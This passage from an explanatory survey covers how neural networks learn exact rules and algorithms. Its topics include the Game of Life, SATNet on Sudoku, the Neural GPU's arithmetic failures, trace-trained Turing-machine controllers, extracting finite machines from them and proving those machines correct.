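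Exact rounding makes training harder. A minimum or maximum depends on only one of its inputs at a time, so the gradient reaches a single variable. Consider the formula (A OR B) AND NOT B, which is true only when A is true and B is false, with OR computed as a maximum, AND as a minimum and NOT B as 1 − B. At A = 0.4 and B = 0.7, its value is min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3, and the gradient lowers B. When B reaches 0.5, the value is 0.5. Lowering B further would reduce the maximum of A and B, raising it would reduce 1 − B, and a small change in A has no effect. Gradient ascent with small steps gets stuck there, although A = 1 and B = 0 would give a value of 1. At the same point, the gradient of the product version raises A and lowers B, moving toward that solution.

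Daniele and van Krieken prove that, for formulas made of clauses, whenever gradient ascent changes the rounded values, it flips one variable in one unsatisfied clause. Gradient ascent is therefore a discrete local search in this setting, related to the WalkSAT algorithm that outperformed OptGNN on random formulas. Like WalkSAT, it can get stuck in local optima, so they add random noise to help it escape.

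### Learning the Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are alive (1) or dead (0). At each step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A cell's next state depends only on the 3 × 3 block centred on it, so the rule can be checked completely by testing all 2⁹ = 512 possible blocks.

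A tiny ReLU network can represent the rule. Let s be twice the number of live neighbours, plus 1 if the cell itself is alive. The cell is alive at the next step exactly when s is 5, 6 or 7, so its next state is

ReLU(1 − ReLU(5 − s) − ReLU(s − 7))

At s = 4, for example, the first inner ReLU is 1 and the result is 0. At s = 6, both inner ReLUs are 0 and the result is 1. Because s is always a whole number, the formula is exact.

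Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, trained networks that had 25 weights and just enough units for a solution like this. Each run used a million random boards of 32 × 32 cells, but only 3 of 64 runs learned the rule. Every run failed when the smallest possible network had to predict two or more steps ahead. More than half the runs learned to predict one step when the network had at least three times as many filters as necessary, but even 24 times as many did not make success reliable for three to five steps.

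The successful runs depended on lucky starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon flipped the sign of one starting weight in a run that had worked, training failed about 20 per cent of the time. When they flipped one sign in a finished solution and trained again, training failed about 90 per cent of the time. This fits the lottery ticket hypothesis, which *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) also offers as a possible explanation. On this view, a large network succeeds because it contains many small subnetworks, at least one of which probably starts with good weights, while a minimal network has only one chance.

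The training data and the type of unit also matter. Springer and Kenyon found that the minimal network succeeded far more often when the boards had a particular density of live cells, and *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) found that a minimal network could learn the rule from a single board. The 2026 paper's remedy is to replace ReLUs with polynomials, which suit the problem because a single quadratic, 2.25 − (s − 6)², is positive at 5, 6 and 7 and negative at every other whole number.

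In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google trained a logic gate network on the same rule. Every cell runs the same circuit, which reads the cell and its eight neighbours and outputs the cell's next state. They trained it on all 512 possible inputs and then kept the most probable gate in each neuron. The resulting circuit reproduced the rule perfectly. It had 3,199 gates, of which 336 did more than pass an input along.

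Testing all 512 cases proves that this circuit is exact in the strict sense. Each cell's next state depends only on its own block, so a circuit that is right in all 512 cases is right on a board of any size. It also stays right for any number of steps, because its outputs are bits and no error can build up. For circuits with too many possible inputs to test one by one, a program that solves logical formulas can search for a counterexample instead.

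Miotti and colleagues' experiment shows that gradient descent can find an exact circuit and that the circuit can remain exact after conversion. It does not fairly compare gates with ReLUs, because their network was much larger than necessary and Springer and Kenyon's larger networks also learned a single step. Their network also did not have to infer anything from partial data, since its training set was the complete truth table, from which ordinary circuit-design software could have built a correct circuit directly.

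In another experiment, Miotti and colleagues trained a network to turn a random 16 × 16 grid into a checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares in 20 steps. The loss compared only the final grid with the target, so training had to find the intermediate steps. Each cell had eight bits of memory. After the researchers removed the gates that did not affect the output, five gates remained. The circuit also produced the pattern on a grid four times larger when run for four times as many steps, and it repaired the pattern after they switched a block of cells off and back on. These tests used particular starting grids, so they don't prove that the circuit succeeds from every one.

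## Sudoku: exact rules inside an approximate solver

A Sudoku player fills in a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3 × 3 blocks contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Some digits, called clues, are already in place, and a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. A conventional program given the rules can solve any such puzzle. A network trained only on puzzles and their solutions must also learn the rules, so it can fail by learning the wrong rules or by applying the right ones badly. Researchers can tell these failures apart in SATNet, a neural network layer for logic problems, because training changes its rules but not the method that applies them.

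### Solving a relaxed puzzle

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) represents a Sudoku board as 729 bits, one for each combination of a cell and a digit. Each rule becomes a set of clauses, such as "the first cell is not 7 or the second cell is not 7". A matrix S stores one clause per row, with a 1 where the clause contains a bit, −1 where it contains the bit's negation and 0 elsewhere. Solving the puzzle means satisfying as many clauses as possible (the MAXSAT problem). SATNet learns the entries of S, which can be any real numbers.

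The layer solves the semidefinite relaxation of this problem, which replaces each bit with a unit vector, as in Max-Cut. One extra unit vector, t, represents "true". When someone writes clauses into S by hand, the column for t contains −1 in every row. A bit that the clues make true gets the vector t, and one that they make false gets −t. The layer then looks for the remaining vectors that minimise

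Σ cᵢⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ, where C = SᵀS

Each cᵢⱼ is the inner product of columns i and j of S. The solver uses coordinate descent. It takes one unknown vector at a time, adds up all the others weighted by their entries in C, and points the vector the opposite way:

vᵢ ← −normalise(Σⱼ cᵢⱼ vⱼ)

The sum excludes vᵢ. The solver repeats this update until the vectors stop changing, and if they have enough dimensions, it converges to the relaxation's optimum.

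For the clause about the two 7s, the row of S is (−1, −1, −1), so every entry of C is 1. If the first cell is 7, its vector is t and the weighted sum is t + t. The second cell's vector then becomes −t, which means "not 7". If the first cell is not 7, its vector is −t, so the sum is t − t = 0 and the clause has no effect on the second cell.

Finally, the layer turns each vector into a probability. If the vector makes an angle θ with t, the bit is true with probability 1 − θ/180°, which is the chance that a random hyperplane leaves both vectors on the same side. At 45°, for example, the probability is 0.75. Training compares these probabilities with the correct solution and adjusts S by gradient descent.

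Wang, Donti and colleagues gave the layer 600 clauses and 300 auxiliary variables, which have no assigned meaning and serve as working memory. After training on 9,000 puzzles averaging 36.2 clues, it solved 98.3 per cent of 1,000 new ones. It did equally well when they scrambled the order of the 729 bits that encode the board, so it did not depend on the board's layout. A convolutional network fell from 15.1 per cent to zero in the same test.

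### Separating the rules from the solver

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, looked for the source of the remaining errors on 4 × 4 boards, which use the digits 1 to 4. They listed all 85,632 puzzles that have one solution and no unnecessary clues, and trained on nine-tenths of them. The table shows how many of the other puzzles they solved with different combinations of rules and solver:

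| Rules | Solver | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Learned S | SATNet's relaxed solver | 99.89% |
| Learned S, rounded to −1, 0 and 1 | Exact | 0% |
| True rules written into S | SATNet's relaxed solver | 53.95% |
| Rules decoded from C = SᵀS | Exact | 100% |

The first and last rows use the same learned weights, so the roughly nine failures in the first row come from the relaxed solver, not the rules.

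Rounding S failed at every threshold tested. One likely reason is that many different matrices S give the same C. For instance, rotating all the columns of S together leaves their inner products unchanged. The solver uses S only through C, so training doesn't push the entries of S towards −1, 0 and 1.

To decode the rules, Li, Guo and colleagues replace the relaxation's vectors with bits. The relaxation penalises two similar vectors in proportion to cᵢⱼ, so the discrete version gives a reward of −2cᵢⱼ whenever bits i and j are equal. This is Max-Cut on a graph with learned edge weights, some of them negative. They prove that, with enough auxiliary variables, such a formula can express any rule in propositional logic. They then convert the learned formula into weighted clauses for the exact solver Gurobi.

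### Clauses that cancel out

The third row of the table is stranger, since the relaxed solver did far worse with the true rules than with the learned ones. Parity, the function that gradient descent has trouble learning when the relevant bits are hidden, shows how this can happen. The rule that z is the parity of x and y takes four clauses:

| Clause | t | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not x, or not y, or not z | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
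| x, or y, or not z | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x, or not y, or z | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| not x, or y, or z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns agree in two rows and disagree in the other two, so their inner product is 0. Each column's inner product with itself is 4. C is therefore 4 times the identity matrix. The objective equals 16 whatever the vectors are, so the solver has nothing to optimise.

The problem comes from how the relaxation scores a clause. It multiplies each of the clause's entries by the matching truth value (1 or −1), adds the products and squares the total to get a penalty. A two-variable clause gets a penalty of 1 if it holds and 9 if it fails, as it should. A three-variable clause gets 16 if it fails, but if it holds, it gets 0 when exactly two of its parts are true and 4 when one or three are. If x and y are both 0, the correct answer z = 0 satisfies all four clauses with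 a penalty of 4 each, for a total of 16. The wrong answer z = 1 also totals 16, because it breaks one clause with a penalty of 16 and satisfies the other three with a penalty of 0.

A similar effect may explain part of the 53.95 per cent. If the rule that a cell holds at least one of four digits is written as one clause, the penalty is 9 when exactly one digit is present, as in every solution, but only 1 when two are. Training can find weights that avoid such effects. SATNet solved parity perfectly when Li, Guo and colleagues wrote it directly into C using two-variable clauses.

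### Proofs about the decoded rules

Li, Guo and colleagues also formally compared the decoded rules with the real ones, for both the original SATNet and SATNet*, a variant that learns C directly and sets its small entries to zero during training. SATNet* had a test accuracy of 99.90 per cent, and about 53 per cent of the entries in its C were zero.

For 4 × 4 boards, they proved that the decoded rules of both versions give the correct answer, and only that answer, on every puzzle with a unique solution. They only had to check the 85,632 minimal puzzles, because adding a correct clue only removes competing answers. After adding one rule by hand, that a cell cannot contain more than one digit, they also proved the stronger property that every best-scoring answer is a real solution, even on boards with several solutions. When they added the same rule to the weights of SATNet*, even the relaxed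 solver got every test puzzle right. An approximate solver's accuracy therefore depends on how the weights express the rules, even when the rules are already correct.

On 9 × 9 boards, Li, Guo and colleagues decoded only the original SATNet, because the variant trained more slowly. The decoded rules had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and two solvers ran for hours without proving them correct or finding a counterexample. They could show only that each of SATNet's wrong answers scored lower than the true solution under the decoded rules, with the auxiliary variables held fixed. This again suggests that SATNet's solver caused the errors, but some other wrong answer could still score higher than the true solution.

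In Li, Guo and colleagues' experiment, SATNet solved 88.30 per cent of the 9 × 9 test puzzles, ten percentage points fewer than in the original paper on the same data. The difference comes from the final rounding. The original experiment implicitly made every cell hold exactly one digit, whereas Li, Guo and colleagues rounded each of the 729 bits separately. If the correct digit has probability 0.45 and the other eight have less, choosing the most probable digit gives the right answer, but rounding each bit at ½ leaves the cell empty.

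### Reading the clues from images

Wang, Donti and colleagues also tried a visual version, in which the clues are images of handwritten digits. They trained SATNet together with an image network that reads the digits and passes its probabilities to SATNet. This system solved 63.2 per cent of the test boards. They estimated that the best possible result was 74.7 per cent, the chance of reading about 36 digits correctly at 99.2 per cent accuracy each.

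Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training data leaked the digit labels. The target solutions included the clue cells, and SATNet passes its inputs through unchanged, so the loss on those cells directly trained the image network to classify the digits. When they removed the clue cells from the loss, accuracy dropped to zero. Even with the leaked labels, 8 of their 10 runs failed. Accuracy on ordinary Sudoku, without images, was 97.6 per cent with or without the change.

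In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) traced the failed runs to a small bug in the gradient code and to the way the model returned its predictions for the clues. To replace the missing labels, they sorted the digit images into nine groups by appearance. Sudoku's rules stay the same if the digits swap names, so SATNet can start learning the rules without knowing which digit each group represents. The solutions for the empty cells then show which digit each group represents. This method solved 64.8 per cent of boards without leaked labels, close to the 66.5 per cent that the corrected SATNet solved with them. But it needs about 88 per cent of the images to be in the right group, and 4 of 10 runs of the sorting step did not reach that accuracy.

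They also pointed out that 74.7 per cent is not a strict limit, because a misread digit may conflict with the others and so reveal the error. SATNet rarely benefited from this, getting at most 3.2 per cent of boards right when one clue was wrong.

### Eighteen numbers instead of half a million

Lim, Oh and Yang (2022), in *Learning Symmetric Rules with SATNet*, reduced the errors by building the symmetries of Sudoku into C. Swapping two digits throughout a solution gives another solution, as does swapping two rows within the same band of three, or two whole bands. The same goes for columns. The weight between two bits can therefore depend only on three things:

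- whether their rows are the same, in the same band or in different bands;
- whether their columns are the same, in the same band or in different bands;
- whether their digits are the same.

That leaves 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 numbers to learn instead of the 531,441 entries of C. Sudoku's rules forbid six of these kinds of pair, such as the same digit in two cells that share a row and a band of columns.

With 18 parameters, the model solved 99.2 per cent of test puzzles. The original design solved 97.9 per cent with auxiliary variables and 88.1 per cent without them. Lim and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for symmetries in a partly trained C. It found all of Sudoku's symmetries in each of ten runs, and the resulting models averaged 99.5 per cent. In filling in missing stickers on a Rubik's cube, using known symmetries raised accuracy only from about 56 to 67 per cent. The symmetric models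 still use the relaxed solver, which probably causes at least some of their remaining Sudoku errors.

### Learning rules for an exact solver

Other researchers drop the relaxed solver and train a model only to produce rules, which an exact solver then applies. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, learn rules that fix how many bits in a set must be 1. Sudoku needs 324 of these rules, each requiring exactly one bit in its set to be 1. The weights that define the sets start as fractions. A penalty t(u − u²) on each weight u pushes it towards 0 or 1, and t grows during training until every weight is 0 or 1. The penalty is the same kind of term that made Max-Cut convex, but with the opposite sign.

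Removing duplicates left exactly the 324 true rules. Training without the penalty and rounding the weights at the end produced a system that solved no puzzles. On visual Sudoku without leaked labels, the full method solved 95.5 per cent of boards, and its errors came from misread digits. When trained on easier boards and tested on harder ones, it kept 93.9 per cent accuracy, while a recurrent transformer reached 21.3 per cent.

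Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, use a small network that takes the positions of two cells and outputs a penalty for every pair of digits they could hold. Training the model to predict each cell of a solved grid from all the others fails completely. Once the model has learned the rule for rows, it can predict any cell from the other eight digits in its row, so the loss is close to zero and the gradient for the column and block rules vanishes. Defresne and colleagues fix this by hiding ten random cells at each prediction, so that the row alone is often not enough.

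After a few minutes of training on 100 solved grids, this method solved all 1,000 test puzzles with 17 clues, the fewest that can determine a unique solution. SATNet solves about 86 per cent of such puzzles. Defresne and colleagues then turned the costs into strict rules by forbidding every pair that had a high cost and never occurred in the training data. This gave 810 constraints, one for each pair of cells that share a row, column or block. These are exactly the rules of Sudoku, so an exact solver that uses them solves every puzzle correctly.

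Both methods assume a form of rule that suits Sudoku, and Defresne and colleagues also give their network the cells' coordinates. Exact solvers can be slow. In a path-planning task on a 20 × 20 map, Li, Huang and colleagues' solver took more than two hours on some inputs. The difficulty also depends on the form of the learned rules. 810 simple constraints are easy to solve and check, but solvers could not handle the hundreds of thousands of clauses decoded from SATNet.

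### Networks without a solver

Networks that have to learn both the rules and a way of applying them have improved quickly. The usual test is now Sudoku-Extreme, a set of puzzles on which a conventional solver has to backtrack many times. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) gives these results for networks that refine an answer over many steps:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) | 55.0% |
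| Tiny Recursive Model, 5 million parameters | 87.4% |
| Several models, using the first to finish | 97% |
| Diffusion model with a persistent memory | 99.90% |

Defresne and colleagues' method solves all the puzzles in its Sudoku-Extreme test after training on variations of ten grids. They suspect that applying the rules is the harder part for a pure network, because difficult puzzles can require more search than it can do. Training can also be unstable. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a recurrent transformer scored 51.4 per cent on 500 of these puzzles after four passes through the training data but 25.4 per cent after six.

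*Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a network that correctly completed 95.2 per cent of larger, 25 × 25 grids with 70 per cent of the cells hidden. None of these scores shows that a network is exact, but a short program can catch any wrong answer by checking the finished grid against the clues and the rules.

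## Addition and Turing machines: recovering and proving an exact algorithm

An addition algorithm has to work on numbers of any length, unlike a Sudoku solver, whose grid always has 81 cells. Tests can't cover every possible input, so only a proof can show that a network adds exactly. Researchers have found such proofs for addition, for multiplication and for a network that runs other programs, but most of them apply to something slightly different from the trained network.

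### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU, an early network for arithmetic, did so well in tests that it seemed to have learned the real algorithm. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it on binary sums and products of numbers with up to 20 bits. The network writes the whole problem into a grid of vectors, then repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The number of updates equals the length of the input, so longer problems get more computation. The best networks made no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, 100 times longer than any in training. Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 versions for each task, and usually only a few of them worked at that length.

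Random tests rarely include the hardest sums. Adding 1 to 9,999 carries a 1 through four columns, and a network that can't pass a carry that far will get the sum wrong. In a random binary sum, each column passes on an incoming carry with probability ½, so a carry travels at least k columns with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Fewer than one random 2,000-bit sum in 500 has a carry that travels at least 20 columns.

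Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) tested such sums in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. Their networks got more than 99 per cent of long random sums right, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 columns. In decimal, where long carries are rarer, most networks became unreliable on carries longer than about six columns. Adding long carries to the training data raised this limit but did not remove it. Networks trained on 20-digit numbers usually handled carries of 20 columns but not of 30.

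Some starting weights gave better results. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 decimal-addition networks that differed only in their random seed. For 94 per cent of them, the error rate rose above 50 per cent at carries of 7 to 9 digits. The best network handled carries of up to 112 digits. By a rough extrapolation, finding one that handled 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

The multiplication networks also failed on trivial problems. One network computed over 99 per cent of random 100-digit products correctly and could compute 2 × 2, but it failed when each 2 had 99 leading zeros.

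### Learning from answers and learning from steps

The Neural GPU learned only from problems and their answers. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no learning algorithm can learn every computable function from this kind of data. In Gold's setting, the learner receives examples one at a time and outputs a program after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always outputs the same correct program.

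Going through all possible programs in order and keeping the first one that fits the examples so far can fail, because a program may run for a very long time on some example, and no algorithm can always tell whether it will ever finish. The learner may wait forever for a program to finish, or move on too early and keep rejecting one that is correct but slow.

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows that the barrier disappears if the learner can observe the computation. Suppose the learner observes everything that a machine with a finite table of rules reads and does. The learner then only has to work out the table, and it can check any guess against the machine's behaviour one step at a time, without waiting for a program to finish.

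Gold's theorem is about the whole class of computable functions, so it doesn't rule out a network learning addition from answers alone. Even seeing a Turing machine's steps doesn't make learning easy in general. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no method can learn every such machine from a reasonably small number of reasonably short observations.

### A controller on a grid

Papazov and colleagues, whose exact controllers appeared in the first section, trained networks on observations of this kind. Each network controls a head on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, the network reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol there, and either moves the head or stops.

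For each task, they designed an expert by hand. An expert is a table of rules with a few internal states, which serve as its memory. The expert for binary addition has 11 states and works much like a person adding on squared paper:

1. It erases the last digit of the right-hand number and remembers it.
2. It walks left along the row below until it reaches a marker under the matching column of the left-hand number.
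3. It adds the remembered digit to that column and passes any carry to the left.
4. It moves the marker one column to the left and goes back for the next digit.

A training trace lists what the expert read, wrote and did at each step but leaves out its internal state. While the expert carries a digit left, it reads a blank, writes a blank and moves left, whether the digit is 0 or 1. Only the internal state records which digit it is, so the network has to develop its own memory.

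That memory is a vector h. For each symbol x, the network has three matrices, and when it reads x it computes

- scores for the symbol to write: Bₓh
- scores for the move: Cₓh
- the new memory: Aₓh

The network then writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. It has no ReLUs or other nonlinear activation functions, yet it can copy any expert exactly. For an expert with 11 states, h has 11 entries, 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. Each matrix Aₓ moves the 1 to the entry for the next state.

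Picking the highest score keeps the symbols on the grid exact, just as a threshold after every step would. But nothing rounds the memory h, so small errors in it can still build up during a long run.

### Tens of millions of correct steps

The table gives the best networks' results. The last column shows how many of the attempted training schedules produced a network that passed every test at the greatest length.

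| Task | Weights | Training traces | Longest input in training | Longest input tested | Successful schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |
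| Running other programs | 4,335 | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols | 3 of 6 |

To pass, a network had to match every one of the expert's actions. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and a successful network got every step right.

Because of the Neural GPU's failures, the arithmetic tests included every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, as well as ten random pairs. All nine binary-addition networks passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed the repeated-digit tests.

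The most ambitious task, in the last row of the table, is to simulate a Turing machine from its rules. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, and for any algorithm there is a Turing machine that carries it out. The expert for this task has 15 states. It reads the machine's rules from the grid and follows them, using three movable bookmarks to jump between the rules and the tape. The network learned from traces of five programs, then ran those programs and five new ones without error on inputs of 500 symbols. One of the new programs, which copies a string, took up to 15.3 million steps.

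Two standard kinds of recurrent network also passed the tests on binary arithmetic after training on the same kind of traces, so the traces and the external grid probably matter more than the matrix design. The Neural GPU needed far more examples, which *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), an earlier version of the work, puts at about 200,000. However, a single trace contains much more information than an answer.

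### Wrong rules that fit every trace

Fitting the training data did not require these networks to learn addition. Papazov and colleagues show this with a 14-state controller that adds correctly only when the left-hand number has at most three digits. It consists of the 11-state expert plus three states that count those digits, and it stops if there is a fourth. Given 1111 + 1, it halts at the fourth step and leaves the problem on the grid unchanged.

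There are 14 binary strings of one to three digits, which gives 196 possible training sums. The faulty controller and the expert produce identical traces on all of them, so even a training set with every short sum could not distinguish the two. A similar controller with 38 states multiplies correctly until the left-hand number reaches six digits.

Some of the networks were large enough to represent these faulty controllers, yet most of those networks still learned rules that worked at 5,000 or 1,000 digits. Gradient descent therefore seems to favour rules that don't depend on length, at least with this design and these starting weights. Papazov and colleagues don't know why, and they don't claim that gradient descent always does this.

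### No test length is enough

Testing 512 cases was enough to check the Game of Life circuit completely, because a cell's next state depends only on the cell itself and its eight neighbours. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine how much testing is enough for controllers on an unlimited grid. Such an algorithm would have to take any two controllers and return a length L such that, if they agree on all inputs up to length L, they agree on all inputs.

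The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it for every program. For any program, one can build two controllers that, given an input of n symbols, simulate the program for n steps using exactly the same actions. Their final actions differ if the program finishes within n steps and are the same otherwise.

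The two controllers agree on every input only if the program never finishes. If someone could compute a sufficient test length L, they could run both controllers on all inputs up to that length and find out whether the program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program.

The theorem rules out a testing procedure that works for every controller, but a proof can still show that a particular controller is correct by analysing what its rules do. This requires rules short enough to analyse. A network whose memory holds 11 numbers of 32 bits each is technically a finite-state machine, but it has about 10¹⁰⁶ possible states, too many to analyse one by one.

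### Extracting a small machine

Papazov and colleagues extract a manageable machine from the network in two ways. One looks at the memory vectors that occur while the network runs:

1. Run the trained network on sample inputs and record every value of h.
2. Link any two values that are closer than a distance ε, and treat each linked group as one state.
3. If the same state and symbol lead to several different groups, merge those groups.
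4. If a group contains conflicting actions for the same symbol, halve ε and start again.

When no conflicts remain, a standard algorithm merges states that behave identically. The method never uses the expert's internal states.

The other method needs a variant of the network in which every column of every matrix is the output of a softmax. Each column of Aₓ gives the probabilities of the next state, and the columns of Bₓ and Cₓ give probabilities for the actions. After normal training, Papazov and colleagues train the network for another 5,000 updates with a penalty of 1 − Σp² on each set of probabilities. The penalty is 0.5 for two equal probabilities, about 0.02 for 0.99 and 0.01, and zero when one probability is 1. They raise the penalty's weight from 0.00001 to 100,000 during these updates, a process they call annealing. They then keep only the most probable entry in each column, much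 as converting a logic gate network keeps only the top gate in each neuron.

| Task | States in the expert | States found by grouping | States found by annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | – |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | – |
| Running other programs | 15 | 44 | 28 |

The two gaps in the table are training failures. On decimal arithmetic, the softmax networks could not fit even very small training sets. Their probabilities quickly moved close to 0 or 1, where a softmax is almost flat, so the gradients vanished and learning stopped. The design that was easier to convert into a discrete machine was therefore harder to train, as with the Gödel logic formulas that survive rounding.

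### Eight proofs of exactness

The extracted machines have more states than the experts because they can handle the same situation in several ways. For example, the binary-addition expert uses one state to read all the digits of the left-hand number, while the machine found by grouping has a separate state for the first digit. Papazov and colleagues therefore had to prove that the extracted machines always behave identically to the experts, even though their rules differ.

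Each proof divides the expert's work into phases, such as "looking for the plus sign" or "carrying a 1 to the left", and matches each phase with one or more states of the extracted machine. For every symbol that can occur in each phase, it then checks that the expert and the machine write the same symbol, make the same move and go on to matching states. If they match at the start and every step preserves the match, they behave identically at every step, on inputs of any length.

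The machine found by grouping needs only 50 of these checks for binary addition and 1,509 for decimal multiplication. A computer program carries them out. Proving which symbols can occur in which phase is harder. In binary addition, for instance, the head always crosses at least two blank cells before it brings a digit to the marker, and the proof derives this from the layout of the grid. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them.

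Each of the eight machines in the table has its own proof. The arithmetic proofs cover numbers of unequal length and numbers with leading zeros, which are among the inputs the Neural GPU failed on. The other two proofs show that the extracted machines correctly run every Turing machine with binary symbols on every non-empty binary input.

Empty inputs are an exception because grouping records only the rules that the sample runs used, and no sample began on a blank cell. The resulting machine has no rule for that case, so a proof that included empty inputs would be false. Annealing gives a rule for every symbol in every state, and its machine handles empty inputs correctly.

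Each of the eight proofs shows that a machine matches an expert procedure that people already knew and had written out in full. The same procedure supplied the training data. An earlier system, the recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter, also had proofs of exactness for addition and several sorting tasks. Its training traces were even more detailed, showing which subprogram the expert was calling at each moment. Neither approach shows whether gradient descent could discover an unknown algorithm and represent it in a form that could be proved correct.

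### What the network itself still needs

The proofs are about the extracted machines. They apply to the trained networks only under assumptions that Papazov and colleagues have tested but not proved.

For the softmax networks, the assumption is about leakage. Ideally, h has a 1 in the entry for the current state and 0 everywhere else. In practice some of the weight leaks into other entries. Let ε be the largest total deviation from the ideal vector, over all valid inputs and all steps. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when h is ideal, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in a score. The network always picks the right action if

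μ > ε + 2ρ

The reason is similar to the margin argument in the first section. The entries of Bₓ and Cₓ lie between 0 and 1, so a total deviation of ε can reduce the gap between two scores by at most ε. Rounding can reduce it by another 2ρ. With a lead of 0.98, leakage of ε = 0.1 and a rounding error of ρ = 0.001, the right action still leads by at least 0.878.

After annealing, the top probability in every column was within 0.00000024 of 1, and within 0.00000012 for the two arithmetic networks. This makes μ almost 1, but it doesn't limit ε, because leakage can accumulate. If each step moved 0.00000012 of the weight away from the right state and nothing moved it back, half the weight would be gone after about six million steps, and the longest addition test has 50 million. Several softmax networks completed runs of that length even before annealing, so leakage didn't cause a wrong action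 in those runs, but this doesn't rule it out on other inputs.

Finite precision can remove the leakage completely. In 32-bit arithmetic, e⁻¹²⁸ is too small to store and becomes zero, so a softmax with large enough differences between its scores outputs exact zeros and ones. A network with such weights would satisfy the condition with no leakage. The longest annealing runs pushed the smaller probabilities down to the smallest positive number the format can hold, but not to zero.

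For the networks analysed by grouping, the assumption is that no further run would add a state or rule to the extracted machine. The machine stopped changing after 4 of the 100 sample runs for binary addition, and after 23 of 100 for the network that runs other programs. The assumption is much less certain for decimal multiplication, where the machine was still changing until run 1,870 of 2,000, and most of those inputs had been chosen to exercise the expert's rules.

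Anyone who needs guaranteed answers can avoid these assumptions by running the extracted machine instead of the network.

### Proofs about very wide networks

Papazov and colleagues prove a machine correct after training, but they can't guarantee beforehand that training will produce a correct one. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves in advance that training succeeds, but only for idealised networks.

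The proof uses neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how a network behaves as its layers become infinitely wide. In this limit, gradient descent can be solved exactly. The trained network's output for a new input depends on how similar that input is to each training example and on the random starting weights. The theory gives formulas for the average output and its spread.

The training examples are not sums with their answers. Each one is a template, a rule for a small block of bits. To add two numbers, every column has four templates:

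- if only the first number has a 1, the result is 1;
- if only the second number has a 1, the result is 1;
- if both have a 1, the result is 0 and there is a carry;
- if there is a carry, it moves to the next column.

For two 10-bit numbers, that makes 40 templates to cover about a million possible pairs. To add 2 and 3, which are 10 and 11 in binary, the network applies the second rule to the right-hand column and the third rule to the left-hand one. This gives 01 with a carry in front, so the result is 101, or 5. Longer carries take more rounds, so the network runs repeatedly on its own output, up to twice for each bit.

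Back de Luca and colleagues encode the templates as perpendicular vectors so that they interfere with one another as little as possible. If a template's rule sets an output bit to 1, the template adds to that bit's average output when it matches the input and subtracts a smaller amount when it doesn't. The average is therefore positive when the correct bit is 1, as long as there are few enough subtractions. For addition, fewer than four are harmless, and there is never more than one.

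This argument covers the average output, but any single network deviates from it at random. Training many networks from different starting weights and averaging their outputs reduces these deviations, and rounding the average to 0 or 1 after every step keeps errors from carrying over. The averaging serves the same purpose as repeated voting in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. The number of networks needed grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, and with that many networks the result is correct on every input with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

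Back de Luca and colleagues prove the same for multiplication, for rearranging bits and for the instruction "subtract and branch if negative". This instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is below zero. Programs made only of this instruction can compute anything a computer can, given enough memory.

The assumptions are strong. Real networks have finite width, and the ensembles are so large that Back de Luca and colleagues trained actual networks only on the simplest task, rearranging bits, with 50,000 units in each. For addition and multiplication, they checked the theory's formulas numerically. The templates also contain the complete algorithm, one rule at a time, so the network has nothing to infer. This is more help than it would get from an expert's traces, which don't show the expert's memory. The input size is also fixed, so a network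 trained for 10-bit numbers can't add 11-bit numbers without new templates and training, whereas the extracted controllers work at any length.

### Graph algorithms

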